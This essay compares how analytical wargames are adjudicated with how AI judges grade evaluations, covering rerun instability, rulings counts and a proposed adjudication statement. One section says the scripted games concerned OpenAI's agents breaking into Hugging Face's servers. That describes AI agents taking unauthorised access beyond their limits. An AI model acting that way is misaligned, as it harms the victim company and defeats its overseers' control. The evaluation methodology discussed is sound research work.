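NATO distinguishes learning wargames, which teach the participants, from analytical wargames, which produce evidence for somebody else. A NATO research group, SAS-139, studied analytical wargames, and its report sets out four requirements for a valid result, drawn from earlier guidance on military experiments. The examples below are about an imaginary game to test a new drone.

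| Requirement | How the game could fail it |
|---|---|
| Players are able to use the new capability | Nobody has taught Blue how to fly the drone |
| Evaluators can detect a change | Scores vary so much between teams that the drone's effect doesn't stand out |
| Evaluators can isolate the reason for the change | The team with the drone was better to begin with, or had played before |
| Evaluators can relate the result to real operations | The drone succeeds because the rules leave out jamming |

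Isolating the reason for a change in results is especially hard when players learn from one game to the next. If every team plays first without the drone and then with it, practice alone could explain any improvement. Having half of the teams play in the opposite order balances the effect of general practice, but it doesn't help much if the first game reveals where Red has hidden its missiles. The organisers could instead randomly assign each team to play either with or without the drone, but they would need many teams because teams differ.

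The requirements also conflict with each other. SIGNAL's short games and fixed rules make it easier to detect a change and isolate its cause, but harder to relate the result to a real crisis. A single large game with serving commanders may be closer to real operations, but without a comparison it cannot show that the drone changed anything.

Research on how to check wargames is scarce. In 2023, Wilden, Nasim and colleagues, in *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*, reviewed papers published since 2012 and kept only 14. They conclude that the lack of any universal method for analysing or benchmarking wargames limits reproducibility. The shortage is probably real, but their search exaggerates it. They used one database of academic abstracts, which would miss most internal military reports, and "validation" was not among the search terms. (One of the 53 papers it did find was about sports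 gloves.)

### Verifying and validating a computer model

A computer combat simulation avoids many of these problems. It repeats its output exactly when given the same inputs and random seed. It can also run thousands of times overnight, but neither repeatability nor the number of runs makes its output accurate.

The US Department of Defense separates three checks. Verification checks whether the program does what its designers specified. Validation checks whether the model represents the real world accurately enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose. A rifle designed to fire one round for each pull of the trigger fails verification if it fires two. The Naval War College's air-combat model, with its outdated figure for night operations, could have passed verification but should have failed validation.

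A combat simulation is accredited for a specific use. It may be accurate enough to teach staff officers to handle reports but not to predict casualties. Someone must therefore decide how accurate it needs to be for each use.

Validating a combat model requires trustworthy data about combat. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of RAND argued that the Pentagon increasingly depended on combat models without doing enough research on combat itself. Modellers had concentrated on computers and software, while the knowledge of warfare behind their models was often weak. Faster computers would not correct the doubtful assumptions that resulted. Davis and Blumenthal wanted sustained research into warfare, using history, exercises and experiments.

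### Testing a model against past battles

Many combat models calculate losses with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, the best-known version is

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

where r is the number of Blue casualties that each Red soldier causes per day, and b is the number of Red casualties that each Blue soldier causes. This is called the square law because numbers count twice: a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to fight on equal terms.

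In *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), J. H. Engel tested Lanchester's equations against the battle of Iwo Jima. He added American reinforcements to the model and estimated that each Japanese soldier caused 0.0544 casualties a day and each American 0.0106. The calculated American strength followed the daily records closely. But Engel had estimated both rates from the same battle, and he had no daily records of Japanese strength to compare with the model. The test therefore showed that the equations could describe the battle afterwards, but not that anyone could have used them to forecast it.

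In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004), Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes used daily data on both armies for a more demanding test. They tried the square law and two alternatives, the linear and logarithmic laws. None fitted particularly well or was consistently better than the others. A variety of Lanchester models matched the data about equally well with suitable coefficients.

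That is a serious problem for anyone using the equations to plan a different battle. Under the linear law, the outnumbered force needs soldiers only twice as effective, not four times. Two models that fit the same battle about equally well could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether to buy better weapons or recruit more soldiers.

### When staff override a simulation

People often change a simulation's results while it is running. *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) describes how staff did this in a US Army-led experiment in March 2011, which had 496 participants and connected five simulation models at different sites.

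Some corrections are hard to object to, such as reversing a result in which a pistol bullet destroys a tank. In one case from the experiment's log, a helicopter crashed because its operator had left the desk during a tornado warning, and staff requested its return. Other problems came from connecting the models. For example, Air Force aircraft could attack targets that their own simulation did not represent, so staff had to work out the damage and report it back.

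Other requests are complaints about losing. In one experiment, a Blue player wanted 15 soldiers restored because an enemy had appeared "out of nowhere". Red explained that the enemy soldier had spent about four hours creeping into the position undetected. The result was reasonable, but the Blue player hadn't expected it.

Yanoschik recommends setting up an adjudication team before the event, with representatives of both sides, a technical expert, an analyst and someone to record every decision. The record prevents errors in the final count. Suppose the enemy destroys ten tanks, staff restore four, and the enemy destroys those four again. The computer may report 14 losses although only ten tanks are gone. Without the record, an analyst could conclude that the enemy's weapons were 40 per cent more lethal than they were.

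Staff also intervene to keep a game going, not just to correct mistakes. Yanoschik says nobody should ever use an override to influence the analytical outcome, but he allows the director to revive an enemy unit that Blue destroyed realistically, so that Blue has somebody left to fight. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a revived enemy can change the rest of the game. Reviving the unit is reasonable if the aim is to watch Blue's staff at work, as long as nobody uses the final losses to compare the two sides.

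The procedure only partly worked. Some players took their complaints straight to the control staff, and many request forms were incomplete or made no sense. There was also no shared record for all the sites, so a distant unit might still believe an air-defence battery was destroyed after staff had restored it. Yanoschik warns that players lose confidence in a model when staff override it without clear rules, but he does not report how many requests the team approved or how far they changed the results.

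Even a fair team can introduce bias when it overrides results, because people investigate results that surprise them and are unlikely to complain about incorrect ones they expected. Over many overrides, the simulation may move towards what the participants already believed, which defeats the purpose of an experiment. Yanoschik suggests research into a policy of never overriding the models. Staff could also keep the original output and analyse it alongside the overridden version.

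### What a wargame can teach

Rubel thinks wargames are most useful where neither an equation nor an ordinary experiment is adequate. He borrows a scale of uncertainty from John Hanley. The scale starts with engineering problems, in which people know everything that matters, and moves through problems with known odds and problems in which opponents choose independently. It ends with problems that people cannot properly define because they understand too little about the important elements, and Rubel puts much of warfare there.

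The knowledge from a game is therefore "indicative". It can reveal possibilities and suggest causes, but somebody must judge whether they apply outside the game. Rubel recommends treating the record as artificial military history and tracing each result back to the decisions and rulings that produced it.

Rubel gives more weight to outcomes under fixed rules than to outcomes under free umpiring. A free umpire may decide what needs to happen for the sponsor's purposes and then choose a battle result that would cause it. Such a game can expose a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show who would win. The distinction is useful, but Rubel's argument for trusting games with fixed rules depends on the rules representing reality well, and attempts to validate Lanchester's equations show how difficult that is to establish.

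Many wargamers object to treating a game as a measurement at all. A contributor to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* complains that senior leaders expect a computerised game to pass or fail a plan like an oracle. The contributor argues that the answer is useless without an understanding of how the game produced it.

Not every game needs to produce a success rate. During the Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking the island. The planners could have recognized that this was possible, and sent out more search aircraft, without repeating the game. According to Rubel, they seem to have ignored the question, and an ambush of that kind destroyed their carriers.

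Insights from wargames can also be wrong, and a wrong insight is as risky to act on as any other wrong conclusion. In a Naval War College game in 2000, the control staff had a small group of experts play the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the group made quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed Blue's commanders to strike first and win easily. People concluded from the game that computer networks were valuable because they made command faster. Rubel rejects that conclusion because real national leaders would not have behaved like the group in the game.

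## How far the wargaming comparison holds for AI evaluation

Wargamers and AI evaluators both depend on rulings about questions with no answer key, but a remedy from one field may not work in the other. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested this by having AI judges rule again on the moves from nine finished games. The games came from the Long Game Project, a consultancy he founded that runs wargames and crisis exercises.

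### The same moves under four methods

The games were about what investigators could prove after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Seven roles, including the AI lab, a regulator and the next generation of agents, followed fixed scripts for six turns. Each action came with stated odds of success and lists of arguments for and against. Each game had 42 actions, 378 in total, though much of the text was repeated across games.

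The published rules turn the stated odds into a difficulty:

difficulty = (100 − stated odds in per cent) / 5 + 1

The player rolls a 20-sided die and adds a bonus, which is mainly the number of arguments for the action minus the number against. The action succeeds if the total reaches the difficulty.

In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success, so the difficulty is 9. The die shows 10 and a bonus of 2 brings the total to 12, so the action succeeds. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it choose the numbers. It set the difficulty at 12 with no bonus, so the 10 failed. With the bonus, the action had a 70 per cent chance under the rules (any roll of 7 or more), compared with 45 per cent under Gemini's numbers. The two rulings would have agreed on 15 of the 20 possible rolls.

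Epstein compared four methods:

- **Rigid:** the published rules decide.
- **Semi-rigid:** an AI judge starts from the rules' numbers and may adjust them, with reasons.
- **Free:** an AI judge chooses the numbers and treats the stated odds as one more claim.
- **Panel:** four AI judges from different developers rule freely, and the median of their implied odds decides.

The equivalents in an AI evaluation would be a fixed scoring rule, a rubric that the judge may adjust, holistic grading and a jury. The die rolls stayed the same throughout, so only a change in the ruling could change an outcome. Epstein also reran two of the judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to see how often each judge's outcomes would change between runs.

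| Change | Outcomes changed, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed, free |
|---|---|---|
| Run Opus 5 again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Run Gemini 3.1 Pro again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Replace Opus 5 with Gemini | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Expected from replacing a judge with an equally inconsistent one | 4.4% | 14.7% |

As Epstein expected, judges were more consistent when they started from a rule. Under free judgement, running the same judge again changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another developer's model. The difference was only about 3 points, and nine games are too few to be confident of even that. An evaluator who reports only the judge's name therefore omits how much freedom the judge had, which mattered more here.

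The semi-rigid judges did more than copy the rules. Opus kept the rules' difficulty on only 16.4 per cent of actions, compared with 92.9 per cent for Gemini, yet Opus was more consistent.

Consistency is also weak evidence that the rules were good. A player who claims a 90 per cent chance gets a difficulty of 3, and a longer list of favourable arguments earns a bigger bonus. An AI evaluation with a similar rule would score a model partly on its own confidence. Epstein acknowledges that traditional rigid adjudication uses tables that don't depend on the player's claim. His experiment shows that judges are more consistent when they are given a starting number, but this would probably be true even if the number were bad.

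*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives an example from ordinary AI grading. The small model LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on all three runs more often than Qwen2.5-7B did (97.3 per cent of responses against 92.3 per cent), but its scores were further from human scores than Qwen2.5-7B's were.

### Stable totals and unstable rulings

Epstein's panel changed 40 of the 378 outcomes the rules had produced. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the number of successes rose by just 8, from 271 to 279. Someone who compared only the two success rates, 72 and 74 per cent, would think the panel had changed little.

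In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) found the same pattern in an ordinary AI evaluation. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, compared two other models' saved answers to 500 mathematics and coding prompts. Repeating the comparison with identical instructions moved the overall score by about one point out of 100 but changed the verdict (win, tie or loss) on 21.2 per cent of prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 verdicts changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other.

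Most of the unstable verdicts were close calls. The verdict changed on a rerun for about 43 per cent of the prompts that the judge had scored as an exact tie, compared with about 5 per cent of those with the widest margins. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports less instability in a pilot in which an AI judge compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each. On average, 6.4 per cent of its verdicts flipped, and the overall winner never changed.

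A stable total is enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better. It may not be enough for a leaderboard, where many models have similar scores. Three identical runs of Yorke's judge ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Nor is it enough if the developer wants to send every response the judge calls harmful to a safety team, because a different run would flag different responses.

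Yorke also provides evidence that the judge's procedure affects its consistency. When the judge gave a verdict without reasoning, as instructed, only 2.0 to 7.0 per cent of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with 17.7 to 21.2 per cent when it reasoned first. But under the standard criteria, the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. The judge probably became more consistent partly because it picked a winner less often, which does not help someone who needs to choose between two models.

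Changing the criteria had a smaller effect. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than with reruns alone. *JudgeSense* (2026) similarly found that rewording the instructions changed verdicts more than the judge's own inconsistency did. Without a rerun for comparison, an evaluator could easily mistake that inconsistency for an effect of the new wording.

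### Counting the rulings behind a conclusion

The Long Game Project had published four findings from its exercise. Epstein traced each to the rulings that produced it, then checked whether it still held with a different adjudicator or in a second run. The six comparisons with the rules cover the panel and versions of Opus running in different software.

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Comparisons with the rules that changed the number of games (of 6) | Second runs that changed it (of 4) |
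|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 0 | 1 |
| Outside investigators gain access | 76 | 2 | 2 |
| New agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Under the published rules, the new agents resumed the earlier work in six of the nine games. This finding depends on whether one action succeeds, so changing a single ruling can reverse it for a whole game. All four second runs changed the count of six; one raised it and three lowered it. The finding based on 190 rulings held in all nine games in every run except one of Gemini's second runs, when it held in eight.

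Epstein concludes that evaluators should count the rulings behind a conclusion before they argue about the quality of the judge. This is a good habit, and it takes almost no effort if they have kept their records. But his results show that the count is only a rough guide. The finding based on 11 rulings was more stable than the one based on 15, and its number of games changed on fewer second runs than the number for the finding based on 76. It also matters how close each ruling is to going the other way, and whether the judge's errors all point in the same direction.

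Chatbot rankings are an extreme example. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes, or about two out of roughly 50,000, changed which model came first. Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, so losing two at random would rarely have this effect. Still, a reader who knew only that the ranking used tens of thousands of votes would have thought first place much more secure than it was.

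Evaluators comparing two models should count how many rulings would have to change to erase the difference between them. Suppose adjudicators find 30 successful attacks in 1,000 responses from one model and 36 in 1,000 from another. Changing just six of the 2,000 rulings could make the totals equal.

### The adjudication statement

Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation publish an adjudication statement, a paragraph on how the judging worked. It would give:

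- the method, including how far the judge may depart from the rubric and whether it may abstain
- the judge's exact version, its settings and the software that runs it
- the rubric and the order in which the judge saw the items
- how often different judges agree
- how much of the final score, or of its variance, depends on the judge
- the size and result of any human audit, and who did it
- the number of rulings behind each main conclusion
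- how often the same judge changes a ruling on a second run.

Epstein says that evaluators can fill in everything except the last item from their existing records. That is optimistic, because many evaluations have never had a second judge or a human audit. In those cases evaluators could write "none", which would at least tell the reader that the check was not done. In his own statement, Epstein admits that he did not record the models' exact versions or settings and that nobody has audited the rulings.

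Epstein suggests letting software score everything it can check, such as whether an AI agent broke a stated constraint, to limit how much the result depends on the judge. If a judge controls 15 of 100 points, changing the judge can move the score by at most 15 points. That limit is clear and easy to publish, but a different judge could still reverse the ranking of two systems that score 72 and 75.

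Yanoschik's record of overruled simulation results serves a similar purpose. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommended written adjudication rules that the sponsor approves, but when an AI developer tests its own model, it would be better for an outside body to approve them.

Most of the statement would also work for human adjudicators, with their expertise, training and working conditions in place of the model version. Repeating the run would take longer, because the adjudicators would need time to forget their first answers. The published accounts of the US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment contain almost none of the information needed to complete the statement.

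### No correct answers and no human umpires

Epstein measured how much the rulings changed, but had no way to tell from the exercise which were right. He plans to have two experienced wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI judges' rulings. That would be valuable, but the free judges and the published rules disagreed on only about 12 per cent of outcomes, so a random sample of 40 would include about five disputed ones. He would learn more by deliberately choosing disputed actions, or by comparing the odds that the human and AI judges gave.

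The nine games also share much of their text, which makes them less independent than they look. Within a game, each judge saw its own earlier rulings, so one unusual ruling could influence the next. Epstein reran the judges about six weeks later without fixing the model versions. Any change in rulings caused by a developer's update in that time would count as inconsistency.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its author re-examined an exercise run by his own organisation, a consultancy that could profit if more people used these methods. His records are available only on request, and the exercise software is not public. He used Claude to write the analysis scripts and draft the text, and Claude Opus 5 was also one of the judges. He discloses all of this, but someone with no stake in the result should repeat the experiment.

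Even if the result holds, it may not apply to rubric grading. Epstein calls the transfer from the exercise to AI evaluation "an argument and not a result". A judge in the exercise estimates the odds that an action will succeed, and a die roll decides the outcome. A judge in an AI evaluation usually reads finished work and decides whether it is good enough, without a die roll to hide small changes in the judge's opinion.

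### Where the two fields match and differ

| | Wargames | AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | None for most moves, since the war may never happen | None for open-ended work, but tests, proof checkers and laboratory results can settle some tasks |
| Adjudicator's power | Decides what happened and what the players learn | Decides what counts as success, usually after the system has finished |
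| Sponsor's interest | A military command may want its new concept to win | A developer may want its model to look safe or capable |
| Judging again | Umpires can rule on old moves again, but cannot know what the players would have done next | New adjudicators can score exactly the same outputs |
| Running again | Players remember the last game, and new players differ | A fixed model can attempt a task thousands of times, but human attackers learn and vary |

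Wargame adjudicators influence the players' next moves, as Downes-Martin stressed. The largest difference in AI evaluation is that an adjudicator who reads a saved transcript can't affect what the AI system did, though they have just as much power over the conclusion. If somebody questions the verdict, other people can read the same transcript.

Epstein avoided this feedback by using scripts, so no player could react to a new ruling. In a live game, the effect of inconsistent rulings could be much larger. If each of 42 outcomes independently had a 3 per cent chance of changing on a second run, about 28 per cent of games would have no changes. With a 15 per cent chance, only about one in 900 would. Under free judgement, players in nearly every game would therefore face a different situation at some point and might choose different moves. Nobody could then tell how much of the final result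 was due to the first changed ruling.

Evaluators who save their outputs can run controlled comparisons that wargamers mostly can't. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that most of the self-described analytic wargames its writers reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately account for errors. It attributes these flaws to a real shortage of resources. AI evaluators have less of an excuse, since judging saved outputs again often takes few resources. Wargamers could also have a second team of umpires rule on a game's recorded moves, even when they lack the resources to replay it.

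### AI evaluations that most resemble a wargame

AI evaluation most closely resembles wargaming when the evaluation is itself a wargame. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) evaluated whether an AI system could play the adversary realistically and coherently as a NATO crisis in the Arctic unfolded. There is no answer key for how a hostile state would behave, and the other players' moves depend on what the AI does. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares national security experts with AI-simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, which provides a human baseline but not a correct answer.

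*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces Snow Globe, a program that uses language models to run wargames in which players may propose any move. AI players can start again without remembering the previous game, which removes one of the main obstacles to repeating a wargame. But if AI systems are both the players and the umpire, the same mistaken assumptions may affect every game.

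The comparison partly holds for live red-team contests. Attackers adapt to the model's replies without an adjudicator being involved, but in the 2024 DEF CON exercise they also adapted to what the judges would pay for. Wargamers' advice to keep criteria stable and record rulings applies directly to a contest like this. It also applies to tests of AI agents in which a person or another model plays the customer and improvises replies, because those replies partly determine what the agent can do next.

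RAND's biological attack plans and the Air Force's battle plans resemble a wargame's opening move. Experts judged each plan, but no opponent responded and the planners never had to adapt. A plan that experts judge sound could still fail at the first surprise. Playing out a few of the best plans against an opponent would test how well the plans hold up and whether the planners can adapt, which grading alone cannot do.

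The comparison with wargaming is weakest when people grade finished documents, proofs or code. Educational testing is a better guide there, because examiners also mark fixed pieces of work. Generalisability theory helps evaluators decide how many graders and tasks to use, while wargaming is more useful for deciding who should control the criteria.

### Wargaming remedies that researchers have tried on AI judging

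The best evidence is for more detailed rules, at least for improving consistency. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, splits grading into narrow items that a judge can assess separately. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times and gave the same ruling every time on 99.2 per cent of 510 items. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre had a similar experience in November 2025, when it tested AI as player and adjudicator in the wargame Frontlines of Rasputitsa. According to its article *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the AI told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors when it ran a game alone. In a later test with people taking part, it followed the rules much better after staff rewrote them in a structured format. The article gives no figures, and the staff may also have learned from the earlier runs.

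Simpler scoring can also raise agreement, though part of the gain may come from how agreement is measured. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement between people and AI judges rose by about 20 points when graders used two categories instead of three. Its measure would give random guesses a score of about 0.50 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three, so measured agreement would rise even if nobody judged more accurately. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

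Panels have had mixed results. Removing any one judge from Epstein's panel changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average, so no single judge controlled it. But he did not run the panel twice, so its repeatability is unknown. The method of combining the judges' views also mattered. On one action, the judges' implied chances of success were fairly close, at 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, although the difficulties they set differed sharply, at 14, 11, 17 and 12. Their bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6 offset much of the difference. Epstein had originally taken the median difficulty and the median bonus separately, which would have given a different ruling from the median odds on 307 of the 378 actions.

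A panel cannot represent a view that none of its members holds. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), 26 AI judges and three trained examiners scored 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. They all gave similar scores on the ten answers for which the official grading rules were clear. On the other five, one examiner disagreed with the other two, and none of the AI judges consistently gave scores like that examiner's. A vote among the AI judges would have looked nearly unanimous on those five answers, despite the disagreement among the examiners.

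Letting judges say "not sure" is another remedy from wargaming, but it failed in Epstein's test because none of them used it. Across 1,511 rulings by panel members, the lowest confidence any judge reported was 0.56, well above the 0.4 threshold for abstaining. This fits Downes-Martin's warning that people who adjudicate unfamiliar problems tend to be overconfident, although he was writing about senior officers. Epstein also expected the panel to disagree most on the actions where its ruling differed from the rules, but the correlation between the two was only 0.02. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes making an AI judge search the web for evidence and try again when its measured uncertainty is too high, then having a person review the case if the judge is still uncertain.

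An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes student wargames at the college in which faculty decided the outcome of large battles and a language model worked out the damage to each side's forces. This keeps the most important rulings with people, but the article doesn't compare these games with ones that faculty adjudicated alone.

Nobody appears to have experimentally tested the remedies aimed at sponsors, such as keeping them off the adjudication team or giving an independent board power over the design. AI evaluators could do this more easily than wargamers. A developer could give the same saved outputs and rubric to two panels, one chosen by the developer and one by an outside body, and hide from both which company had made the model. If the developer's panel consistently gave more favourable verdicts, the gap would be an estimate of how much the choice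 of adjudicators affected the result.
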